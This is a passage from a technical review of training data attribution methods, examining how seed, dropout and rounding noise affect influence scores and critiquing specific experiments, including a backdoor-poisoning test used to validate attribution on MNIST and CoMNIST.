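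On CoMNIST, averaging did not make leave-one-out scores more consistent, roughly as the formula predicts. If we take 0.004 at face value, λ is about 250, so averages of 20 would correlate at 0.07, and reaching 0.5 would take about 250 models. K and Søgaard conclude from such results that leave-one-out influence can't serve as a gold standard for neural networks. The MNIST figures support a milder conclusion, since averaging did reveal some common effect. But a leave-one-out experiment with one run per example is clearly useless as a standard here. Later work has used ensembles mainly for estimators, where each additional model provides scores for all the training examples at once.

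### A stable score can be wrong

A method that ignored the model and scored training images by how closely their pixels matched the test image would give the same scores for every seed, but those scores would contain no information about what training did. So K and Søgaard needed a separate test of whether influence scores were right.

They used a backdoor attack. On MNIST, they added a small pattern, the trigger, to 100 zeros in the training set and relabelled them as ones, so that the network would learn to classify images with the trigger as ones. They added the same trigger to 100 test zeros. If the network classifies one of these as a one, it most likely learned to do so from the poisoned training images, because the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data. A good method should therefore give the poisoned images higher influence scores than clean images of either class. K and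 Søgaard did the same with the letters of CoMNIST and averaged the scores over 20 models trained on the poisoned data.

Averaged scores from every method identified the poisoned images on MNIST, but on CoMNIST only those from Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn did. Representer points and Grad-Dot failed on CoMNIST even though their averaged scores on the clean data had correlated across seeds at 0.943 and 0.865, respectively. Checking only whether the scores were stable under new seeds would not have revealed these failures.

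The paper contradicts itself about Grad-Cos. The caption of its stability table describes representer points, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos as the least sensitive methods and the worst in the later experiments, and the introduction lists Grad-Cos among the methods that fail on one of the datasets. But the discussion of the poisoning results and the caption of the figure that plots them count Grad-Cos among the successes on CoMNIST. These two passages describe the results more directly, so they are probably right. If so, the study shows that stable methods can fail, but not that greater stability means lower accuracy, because Grad-Cos had the highest correlations and also found the poisoned examples.

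The test is also rather coarse. It compares the average score of the poisoned images with the averages for the two clean classes, so a method can pass even if its scores for individual images are unreliable. Influence functions passed on MNIST although their scores for individual images showed no agreement between runs.

K and Søgaard rejected two simpler checks. The first is whether, when a test example is a copy of a training example, the original is the most influential. It may not be, because removing an original that lies far from the boundary between the classes may change nothing, while removing another example close to the boundary shifts the prediction. The second is whether the most influential example belongs to the predicted class. It doesn't have to, because a network learns what a cat looks like partly from pictures of other things. The poisoning test is less open to such objections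 because the experimenters decided where the association came from.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed influence scores from untrained, randomly initialised networks and used them to predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of 5,000 examples. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all did better than chance, and TRAK improved as it averaged over more untrained networks. Representer points were close to random. Some of the agreement between scores from different trained networks may therefore come from similarities in the data that are visible without any learning. These similarities do help to predict influence, but the agreement they produce would persist even if the scores captured nothing specific to training.

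### Training noise or a failing estimator?

Influence functions did worst of the estimators in K and Søgaard's comparison. They differ from Grad-Dot mainly by including an inverse curvature matrix. On MNIST, scores from runs with different initial weights had a correlation of 0.782 for Grad-Dot and 0.023 for influence functions, so nearly all of the extra disagreement must come from the inverse.

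The inverse divides the gradient's component in each direction by h + δ, where h is the curvature in that direction and δ is the damping. In a neural network some values of h are slightly negative, so h + δ can be slightly above or below zero. A small difference between two trained models can then turn a huge positive contribution into a huge negative one. K and Søgaard observed that scores were sensitive to damping, which fits this explanation, and they used the exact Hessian, which rules out sampling error. Occasional enormous scores would also explain why averaging over 20 models failed to help. If the same images get large scores in every run but with unpredictable signs, the top tenths would overlap by more than 10% while the correlation stayed near zero, which is the pattern in the table. If this explanation is right, the disagreement starts as training noise and the estimator amplifies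 it. A simple test would be to raise the damping until the scores stabilize.

Basu and colleagues had already found that influence functions often fail to match retraining, and some of their experiments involve almost no training noise. They trained small networks on the 150-flower Iris dataset, using the full dataset at every step of gradient descent, so batch order could not vary. They then removed one flower at a time, continued training from the finished weights, and compared the estimated and actual changes in loss. A low correlation between the two must come from the estimator or from training that had not fully converged. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. For one deeper network, increasing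 the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 and reduced the curvature of the loss.

Results for larger networks were more mixed. On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a small convolutional network of 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for the 13-layer network VGG13 was higher without weight decay (0.79) than with it (0.67). For the small network, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it dropped when Basu and colleagues retrained without images of low estimated influence instead of the top ones. Any noise in the retraining should cause such a drop, because low-influence images have smaller effects.

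On ImageNet, the retraining itself made the comparison unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million images and picked two test images. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time, training for two more epochs after each removal. The measured effects had correlations below 0.15 with the estimates. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing a single image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that large, so the low correlations provide very little evidence about influence functions at this scale.

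Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, dispute the trends with depth and width. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of either on the correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. This criticism is fair, because without repeated runs, an apparent difference between two architectures may come only from their initial weights. Unlike the original experiment, however, theirs retrained only the last layer after removing a flower and computed influence only for that layer's weights. Fitting the last layer on fixed features is a convex problem however deep the network below it is, so this version had little chance of showing the effect of depth.

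Their other objections are to how researchers check influence functions. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and they show two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 where the estimates follow the true changes in one but clearly don't in the other. They also found that the test loss during retraining settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, a sign that the network had left the minimum around which the influence function extrapolates. On larger networks, though, they saw the same sharp decline as Basu and colleagues, and they admit they could not establish where or why the validation procedure fails. The reply weakens the claim that depth and width are to blame, but it doesn't show that the estimates are good, and K and Søgaard's near-zero agreement appears in both kinds of correlation.

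A more useful way to divide the blame comes from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the gap between influence functions and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- the difference between retraining from the original initial weights and from the finished weights
- the effect of damping, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones
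- the effect of further training on a model that had not converged
- the error from extrapolating along a straight line
- the error from solving the equations approximately

The first three dominated in all the neural networks Bae and colleagues tried. They regard these as differences between questions rather than errors, and they define a question that influence functions do answer: how would the finished model change if we raised its loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data? On MNIST, influence estimates for five architectures had Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the resulting changes in test loss. Their correlations with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Each of these correlations is based on only 20 removed examples, so chance alone could produce values of about ±0.45.

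By this account, an influence function can be right about each of two models and still give different scores, because the two models would respond differently. But Bae and colleagues used a version of the curvature matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, so their good results may not carry over to the exact Hessian that K and Søgaard inverted. The first of their five parts also contains training noise, because they retrained from scratch only once per removed example. Jordan's experiments showed that a tiny disturbance at the start can separate two runs almost as much as a new seed. Some of what Bae and colleagues call a different question is therefore ordinary variation between runs, and their design doesn't let them measure how much.

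### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These early studies used small networks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks that the networks had nearly solved. *f-INE* repeated the comparison in 2025 at a similar scale, with a small fully connected network on part of MNIST. Two runs differed only in the order of the first two training images of one class. The first of these images got a high score in the run that used it early and a much lower one in the other, but two runs are too few to show that its position caused the difference. Across several shuffles, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples.

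This looks worse for TracIn than K and Søgaard's results partly because the two papers measure overlap differently. *f-INE* divides the number of examples that two selections share by the number that appear in either. On that scale, the 79% overlap K and Søgaard found for checkpoint TracIn would be about 0.65.

*f-INE* also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds and found that its own method's scores varied 64% less across seeds than those from LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. It measured variation by dividing the standard deviation of each example's scores across seeds by the absolute value of their mean, then averaging this ratio over the dataset. An example whose mean score is near zero can have a very large ratio even if its scores barely change, so the average gives a lot of weight to the least important examples.

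*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports much higher agreement. It traces the behavior of tabular models to the synthetic tasks used in their pretraining. Across variants with different seeds and checkpoints, the stability of the rankings was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Combining the scores of all tasks from the same generating mechanism raised these to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Influence functions were the most stable method here but the least stable in K and Søgaard's study, so their instability is not a fixed property of the method. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the later study scores whole tasks rather than single examples, and because two checkpoints from the same run share most of their training history. The 2026 paper also notes that influence functions and TracIn can each be reproducible and still disagree about which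 tasks matter.

The evidence from language-model pretraining concerns broad kinds of text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores an example by how far its update moves the weights towards their final values, without reference to any test example. It covers 18 pretraining runs of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Twelve of these came from a set of models trained with different seeds, and six of the twelve varied only the data order or only the initial weights. Literature was more influential early in training and scientific and technical text later, and this pattern was broadly the same in all the configurations. Two runs could share this pattern and still rank individual texts quite differently. Determining whether one text's score exceeds the noise requires a significance test on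 that text and a particular output.

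## Experiments that test whether one example's effect exceeds the noise

Nguyen and colleagues ran significance tests on small image datasets. They retrained a network many times with and without each training image. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they then tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero.

The experiments used two datasets. MNIST3 contains three of the ten MNIST digits, with 150 training and 900 test images, or 135,000 training-test pairs. The other is a part of CIFAR-10 with 500 training and 500 test images, or 250,000 pairs. The main model was a small network with two convolutional layers. It trained in batches of 32 images, for 15 epochs on MNIST3 (about 75 updates) and 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 (about 480 updates). It classified 97% of the MNIST3 test images correctly but fewer than 40% of those from CIFAR-10, although it had learned almost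 all of its training images.

Nguyen and colleagues trained ten times with a given image and ten times without it. They saved a checkpoint after each of the last five epochs of every run, which gave T = 50 models for each side of the comparison. Each removed image requires its own ten runs, so one experiment on MNIST3 takes about 1,500 runs.

The test statistic is

t = d̄ / √(V/T²).

Here d̄ is the average loss without the training image minus the average loss with it. V is the variance of the loss difference between a model trained without the image and one trained with it, over all T² = 2,500 combinations. The statistic gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if removing the image had no effect on average. The table shows p-values averaged over all pairs. "One more step" is the change in loss after one additional training step on the image.

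| Data | What varies | Leave-one-out | One more step | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST3 | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST3 | Batches only | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.438 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches only | 0.487 | – | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

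Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often overshadows the influence of a single training image. The average leave-one-out p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 only on MNIST3 with fixed initial weights. For the last row, the paper's appendix gives 0.623 for leave-one-out instead of 0.487.

### What is wrong with the test

Dividing V by T² treats the 2,500 differences as independent measurements, but they come from only 100 models, each of which appears in 50 differences. V is about 2σ², so the formula gives d̄ a standard error of √2σ/50, or 0.028σ. With 50 independent models on each side and no shared draws, the correct value would be √(2σ²/50), or 0.2σ, seven times larger. But checkpoints from consecutive epochs of one run are probably very similar. If they are practically identical, there are only ten independent models on each side, and the standard error is 0.45σ, about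 16 times what the formula gives.

An error of this size makes p-values much too small. If no training image had any effect, all runs were independent and the noise was normally distributed, p-values would average 0.5 in a calibrated test but between about 0.04 and 0.09 in this one. The average of 0.025 for MNIST3 is not far below that range, so by itself it is weak evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation that almost every training image influences every test image.

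Another error works in the opposite direction, raising the p-values. The runs with and without an image started from the same initial weights, so part of their noise cancels in d̄. V doesn't reflect this because nearly all of its 2,500 combinations pair models from different seeds. If r is the correlation between paired runs, the two errors offset each other at r = 0.98 when all the checkpoints count as independent, and at r = 0.996 when only the ten runs do. In each case, a higher correlation makes the p-values too large.

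The results suggest that r was often above that value. Real effects can only pull the average p-value of a calibrated test below 0.5, yet the leave-one-out average is above 0.5 in 12 of the 18 experiments in the appendix, including all nine on CIFAR-10. Chance could push one average above 0.5, especially because the pairs share models, but it is very unlikely to do so in all nine CIFAR-10 experiments. For the formula to produce an average of 0.692, r would have to be at least 0.994. That is far higher than Jordan's results imply for networks trained from scratch, though it may be possible for a small network after 480 updates. If r was lower, the published p-values must come from a calculation that differs from the published formula.

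A better test would use the pairing by taking the difference in loss between the two paired runs for each seed, averaging it over the five checkpoints, and applying an ordinary t-test to the ten resulting numbers. This needs no new training runs and could well find clear effects in pairs that the published test classed as noise.

### What an average p-value can show

Even with a calibrated test, an average p-value gives little information about individual pairs. An average of 0.331 could mean that about a third of the pairs have unmistakable effects and the rest have none, or that most pairs have weak effects. Distinguishing these cases requires the full distribution of p-values.

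A p-value also depends on the number of runs, and with enough runs any nonzero effect becomes significant, however small it is compared with the noise. In this test, a pair reaches p = 0.05 when √V, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs with different seeds, is about 25 times d̄. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on pairs whose noise is much smaller than their effect, and a pair with a p-value below 0.05 can be very far from meeting that standard.

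If the p-values do come from the formula, each one can be converted back into a ratio of √V to the measured average effect. The ratio is about 22 for a p-value of 0.025, 51 for 0.331 and 126 for 0.692. These conversions don't depend on whether the test is calibrated. They support the paper's main claim for the simplest kind of experiment, which compares one run with an image to one run without it, under different seeds. Such an experiment would reveal almost nothing about a typical pair. The ratios don't show how much noise remains when the two runs share a seed.

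### Initial weights and batch order

The p-values were lower when only the batches varied, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the initial weights cause more variation than the batches do. The missing pairing weakens this conclusion, because any variation that the initial weights cause in both runs of a pair enters V but cancels in d̄. That variation raises the p-values without making the measured effect less certain.

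Other studies mostly find that initial weights and data order cause about equal variation, though they measured models' accuracy and predictions rather than influence scores. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 networks per source on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.25 when only the data order did. Two networks disagreed on 10.7% and 10.6% of test images, respectively. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated training 200 times per source on five tasks and also found that the two sources produced similar variance. For leave-one-out scores, K and Søgaard found hardly any agreement between runs, whichever source varied.

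Most of these networks trained for much longer than 75 updates. In a very short run, a network may stay close enough to its starting point for the initial weights to matter more than the order of the batches. The MNIST3 result could therefore hold in that setting without applying to ordinary training.

The experiments with fixed initial weights also have a narrower scope, because all ten shuffles started from the same weights. An image that consistently raises the loss from those weights might lower it from others, and running more shuffles would not reveal this.

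### Larger networks and larger datasets

Nguyen and colleagues report that the average leave-one-out p-value on MNIST3 rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. They fine-tuned the pretrained transformer with LoRA, which trains only small added layers. They conclude that scores become less reliable as models become more complex.

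The difference between the two-layer and three-layer results probably comes from varying the initial weights rather than from depth. According to the appendix, the initial weights varied in the three-layer experiments, while only the batches varied in the two-layer experiment that gave 0.025. When the initial weights varied in both, the extra layer made almost no difference. The figures were then 0.331 for two layers and 0.370 for three, and on CIFAR-10 they were 0.692 and 0.687.

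The transformer's p-values are much higher than the two-layer network's in a like-for-like comparison, but size is only one possible reason. The transformer had about 600,000 trainable weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer network. It also started from pretrained weights and classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One image out of 500 may have little effect on such a model, which would explain the high p-values. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks tend to be more stable, so r may be especially high here. The published test would then overstate the noise most for the transformer, and a paired test might even give it lower p-values than the two-layer network.

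Nguyen and colleagues also varied the training set size for the two-layer network, with different initial weights, and calculated average p-values for leave-one-out.

| MNIST3 training images | Average p-value | CIFAR-10 training images | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 | 100 | 0.665 |
| 60 | 0.421 | 200 | 0.552 |
| 90 | 0.714 | 300 | 0.543 |
| 120 | 0.675 | 400 | 0.619 |
| 150 | 0.331 | 500 | 0.692 |
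| 180 | 0.374 | 600 | 0.665 |

They describe p-values that rise and then fall. They attribute the rise to the growing number of possible batches, and the fall to scores that become small for all pairs and therefore vary less. The described pattern fits MNIST3, but on CIFAR-10 the p-values fall and then rise. The explanation for the fall is also doubtful, because a p-value depends on the ratio of effect to noise, and shrinking both equally leaves the p-value unchanged.

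The smallest dataset is a special case because it has only 30 images. They fit into a single batch, so training consisted of 15 updates on the same batch, and each image made up a tenth of its class. The table covers too few dataset sizes, and its pattern is too uneven, to establish a trend.

The paper's largest experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images. Nguyen and colleagues removed 100 of them, one at a time, and measured the effect on ten test images. The average p-value for leave-one-out was 0.761, so the fall in p-value between 90 and 150 images did not continue.

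### Whether the estimators track retraining

For the two-layer network on MNIST3 with varying initial weights, Nguyen and colleagues averaged each score over the 50 models and compared these averages with the average leave-one-out effects. None of the estimators correlated with leave-one-out, but influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos correlated considerably with the effect of one more training step, apart from differences in sign convention. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these methods describe a small local change to a finished model, whereas retraining changes the model globally.

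Retraining noise could also explain the low correlations. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the pairs with a leave-one-out p-value of at most 0.05, the correlations rose but remained weak. This makes a real disagreement more likely but doesn't prove one, because pairs with such p-values can still be very noisy.

Grad-Cos had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST3, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident and warn against estimators that are much more stable than the effect they are meant to estimate. The warning is sound, although the low p-value is not itself an error. Grad-Cos may reflect which images share a class, as it probably did in K and Søgaard's experiments, and a shared class doesn't imply that removing one image would change the loss on another.

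A more recent experiment found moderate agreement between influence scores and careful retraining. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on 1,024 text sequences. They removed 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time and retrained with 50 seeds for each, which took 2,550 runs including those on the full data. Paired runs shared their initial weights and batches. Removing a sequence left its batch one example short, so the other sequences stayed in their original batches. Li and colleagues also switched dropout off and used deterministic algorithms.

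They averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the 50 seeds, then compared how the two ranked the 50 removed sequences for each of 487 validation texts. The average Spearman correlation was 0.36 for an existing version of influence functions and 0.40 for their own version. The confidence intervals are narrow, about ±0.012, but they account only for the choice of validation texts, not for the choice of seeds or removed sequences.

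So the estimates contain real information about single examples, at least in this setting. The experiment differs from that of Nguyen and colleagues in its model, data, number of seeds and pairing, so it can't show which of these changed the result. Li and colleagues also don't report how much noise remained in the averaged effects. If a lot remained, 0.40 understates how good the estimators are. Comparing the average effects from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would show roughly how much noise remained.

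### Pairs that stand clear of the noise

Nguyen and colleagues found some low-noise pairs in most of their experiments. They found more when the initial weights were fixed, and practically none with the vision transformer. They recommend evaluating attribution methods only on such pairs, and trusting scores in practice only where the expected noise is low. They say attribution can't be used where no such pairs exist.

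The recommendation is sensible, but a p-value below 0.05 is not enough to identify these pairs. Among 250,000 pairs with no effect, a calibrated test would produce about 12,500 such p-values. The experiment also tends to overestimate the effects of the pairs that pass, because noise that inflates a measured effect helps the pair pass. Retesting these pairs with new seeds would address both problems.

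Finding low-noise pairs means retraining many times with and without each example, which already gives the leave-one-out effects and makes an estimator unnecessary. It would take less compute to calculate an estimator's scores under several seeds and see which pairs vary little. Nguyen and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They found that the standard deviations of most estimators correlated well with those of leave-one-out, but the p-values correlated poorly. An estimator may therefore identify which pairs are noisy without identifying which ones have an effect that exceeds the noise. A pair can have a low standard deviation simply because the training example has almost no effect in any run.

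Checking several seeds is still worthwhile when the scores guide a decision. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in each dataset and ranked the training images by self-influence, separately for each of 50 models. The share of wrong labels near the top of the ranking varied widely from model to model, so someone with only one model would not know whether its ranking was good or bad.

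Any test of the average effect will also miss some real influence, because removing some examples mainly changes the spread of results across runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues found. It can also miss effects that occur only in some runs. *f-INE* compares two harmful examples with the same average effect. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Without any other noise, a single pair of runs, with and without the example, would reveal the first effect, but the average effect of the second example would reach two standard errors only after about 36 pairs.

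### Dropout

No published experiment appears to have varied only the dropout seed and tested whether a single example's effect exceeds the resulting noise. Nguyen and colleagues varied initial weights and batches but not dropout on its own, and Li and colleagues turned dropout off. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) uses dropout to compress the gradients from which scores are computed, so its dropout adds randomness to the estimator rather than to training.

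The nearest evidence concerns model outputs. Summers and Dinneen trained a small language model 100 times with different initial weights and 100 times with different random operations during training. The standard deviation of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.20 in one set of runs and 0.19 in the other, and pairs of models disagreed on 17.3% of predictions in both. The random operations were a form of dropout and random variation in the length of the training text segments. One seed controlled both, so the result does not isolate the effect of dropout. Bouthillier and colleagues varied the dropout seed separately, but they measured only test performance.

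Dropout probably adds noise to influence scores, and in long training it may add as much as new initial weights would. How much it adds in a short fine-tuning run is an open question. To measure this, an experiment could fix the initial weights and batches, give the removed example zero weight, and vary only the seed for the dropout masks.

### From hundreds of examples to millions

The datasets were small enough to test every pair, which would be infeasible at a realistic scale. Even with only 150 training examples, training noise can hide the effect of a single one. An example usually matters less in a larger dataset, so its effect should be harder to detect there.

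The p-values can't be extrapolated to large datasets, because the noise changes with dataset size as well as the effect. More data usually means more updates, which give paired runs more time to drift apart, but it can also produce a better model whose loss on a typical test example varies less. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified most of its test images, and its losses on them may have been unusually erratic.

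Large datasets also contain rare examples that strongly affect particular outputs, and random sampling is likely to miss them. The experiment on the full MNIST dataset tested 1,000 of about 600 million possible pairs of training and test images. If one pair in 10,000 had a strong effect, each test image would have about six influential training images, but the experiment would have had only about a 10% chance of including any such pair. Its average p-value of 0.761 therefore describes ordinary pairs, not the few top-ranked examples that people who use influence scores mostly care about.

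Li and colleagues tested the highest-scoring examples in a dataset of 232,585 blocks of text. For each of ten validation texts, they removed the 128 training blocks with the highest scores, about one in 1,800, and retrained with three seeds. The perplexity of the validation texts rose by about 0.9 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring blocks instead lowered perplexity by less than 0.1. Both removals shortened training by the same amount, so the difference must come mainly from which blocks were missing. If the effects simply added up, each top block would account for about 0.007 of the rise on average. The experiment doesn't show whether a single block's effect of that size would exceed the noise.

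## Experiments on rounding error and non-deterministic hardware

Li and colleagues gave their paired runs a shared seed and also used deterministic algorithms. A shared seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding. On an ordinary graphics processor, a difference in the last digit of a sum can therefore lead two runs with the same data and seed to produce different models.

### Why the order of a sum matters

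Computers keep a fixed number of significant binary digits for each number and round off the rest. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training language models, keeps eight, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

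Longer formats have the same problem, but with smaller errors. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶.

Rounding error is tiny in most sums. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added up random 64-bit numbers, shuffled them and added them up again. With a million numbers, the two totals differed by less than 10⁻¹², or a few parts in 10¹⁵. They also ran the same parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different results. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten results were identical. The size and distribution of the rounding errors depended on the processor and the summation method. One method gave normally distributed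 errors and another did not, so a statistical model of rounding noise can't assume a normal distribution.

### How the order changes between runs

When groups of threads share a long sum, the fastest method is for each group to add its partial total to the result as soon as it finishes. Each group uses an atomic addition, which no other group can interrupt, so no partial total is lost or counted twice. However, the order of the additions depends on the order in which the groups finish.

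Qiang and colleagues trace where this happens in a language model. In the backward pass of attention, the gradient for each query is a sum over the positions it attends to. The usual program spreads these positions over many processing units and combines their contributions with atomic additions. Matrix multiplication varies between runs only if the program also splits the summed dimension among units, which large training batches rarely require. The forward pass of attention and the normalization layers usually complete each sum within a single group of threads, in a fixed order.

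The choice of kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the processor, can also change the order of additions. Some libraries time several kernels for the same operation and keep the fastest, which may differ from run to run. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how, in language models that serve users, a different batch size changes how a kernel divides up a matrix product, and therefore the order of additions, even if the kernel is deterministic. Similarly, if a leave-one-out experiment leaves one batch an example short, the results for the remaining examples in that batch might round differently. Giving the left-out example zero weight instead of removing it keeps the batch at its full size.

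### Training runs that differ only in rounding

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the noise due to rounding from other training randomness. In one condition they fixed every seed and let the hardware and software vary the rounding. In another they varied the seeds and used deterministic operations. They trained ten networks per condition, or five for the large ImageNet dataset, and counted the test images on which two networks disagreed. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, networks that differed only in rounding disagreed on 14.68% of images, compared with 14.89% for networks with different seeds.

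Summers and Dinneen found the same on CIFAR-10 when only a low-level library ran non-deterministically. This non-determinism changed the output of a single operation by just 0.003%. To find the smallest disturbance that would have the same effect, they kept everything else deterministic and changed one weight in the first layer by a single bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The table compares such disturbances with full changes of seed.

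| Study | Network and data | What differs between runs | Disagreement | Disagreement with different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Hardware and software rounding | 14.68% | 14.89% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | Rounding in one library | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | One bit of one weight | 10.6% | 10.7% |
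| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-18, ImageNet | One bit of one weight | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | Small language model, Penn Treebank | One bit of one weight | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Summers and Dinneen | Small convolutional network, MNIST | One bit of one weight | 0.30% | 0.56% |

Once the rounding differs, sharing a seed removes almost none of the disagreement in any row except the last, MNIST, where it removes almost half. Much of the evidence on influence scores comes from MNIST, so it may make shared seeds look more useful than they would be on harder tasks.

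Jordan reports that using a different first batch acts much like a small change to one weight, as does computing just the first step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, which changes only the rounding. As with the altered weight, the effect was probably smaller in short training runs, where the final model still depends partly on the starting point.

Training results can still differ on deterministic hardware if the data arrive in a different order. Zhuang and colleagues trained small networks on a TPU, a chip designed to execute the same program identically every time, and varied only the order of the CIFAR-10 images. In one case, a single batch held all 50,000 images, so every ordering would have the same gradient in exact arithmetic, but the trained networks still made different predictions. Two shared-seed runs therefore need each example in the same batch and in the same position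 within it.

Networks trained with different rounding are about equally accurate overall. For the ResNet-50, rounding alone gave a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy. Accuracy on a single class varied more, up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. Sample size explains part of this. A CIFAR-100 class has a hundredth of the test images, so its accuracy would vary 10 times as much even if errors were independent, and 23 is the figure for the most variable of 100 classes. Small-sample variation still matters for influence scores, because a score usually concerns one test example, the smallest possible sample.

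### From a last digit to a different model

Suppose two runs start with identical weights and the same first batch, but two partial totals are added in a different order by an atomic addition, so one coordinate of the gradient differs in its last digit. The optimiser then updates the weights by the gradient times the step size. Often the difference disappears here because it is too small to change the stored weight. In a network with millions of weights, however, a few updates will land close to the boundary between two representable numbers, and those weights will round up in one run and down in the other.

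At the next step, the model uses the altered weights to process every example in the batch. This slightly changes the activations of later layers, then the losses, and then the gradients of nearly all the weights. A change that began in a few weights has now spread to almost all of them, though it is still tiny.

From here, each step shrinks the existing difference in some directions and enlarges it in others, as the theory of removing an example describes. The activation functions can also make the difference jump. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs. If a unit's input is very close to zero, it may be positive in one run and negative in the other, so the unit contributes to the gradient in only one run. Shanmugavelu and colleagues attribute the extreme sensitivity of training to this combination of repeated steps and nonlinear activation functions.

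Differences between runs can grow quickly. In the one-bit experiment of Summers and Dinneen, the accuracies of one pair of networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, about 300 steps into training. The gap later closed, and the runs produced two different networks of similar quality, with final accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12% and average test losses of 0.3519 and 0.3434.

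Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between two such networks does not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple model of chaos. They also could not explain the loss barriers by supposing that both networks had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order, because rearranging the neurons to match as closely as possible did not lower the barriers.

The difference between networks also stops growing eventually. When Zhuang and colleagues combined rounding noise with different seeds, their residual networks disagreed roughly as much as with either source alone, or slightly more. One source of noise already makes the networks differ about as much as training on the same data allows, so a second source adds little.

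Summers and Dinneen found that the same one-bit changes had almost no effect on a convex problem, training linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. No test prediction changed in any run, and the standard deviation of the average loss was about 10⁻⁷. Adding a single fully connected hidden layer raised that standard deviation to 0.0051.

### When in training rounding matters

The studies disagree about how long this sensitivity lasts. Kwok and colleagues found that it drops steeply within the first 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only an alteration of about 10% of the initial weight scale still produced a loss barrier. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for some number of epochs before letting a source of randomness vary. Even after 50 identical epochs out of 500, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start, and the variation declined only gradually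 as the randomness was introduced later.

The experiments differ in two ways that could explain this. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, while Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on until the end of training. The two groups also measured different things, and networks with no loss barrier between them can still disagree on individual images. Non-deterministic hardware disturbs every step, which resembles Summers and Dinneen's design, but each disturbance is far smaller than a new shuffle of the data.

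It is unclear whether a short deterministic phase at the start of training would keep two runs close together. An experimenter could test this easily by using deterministic kernels for the first few percent of training, switching to the fast ones, and measuring how much two otherwise identical runs disagree at the end.

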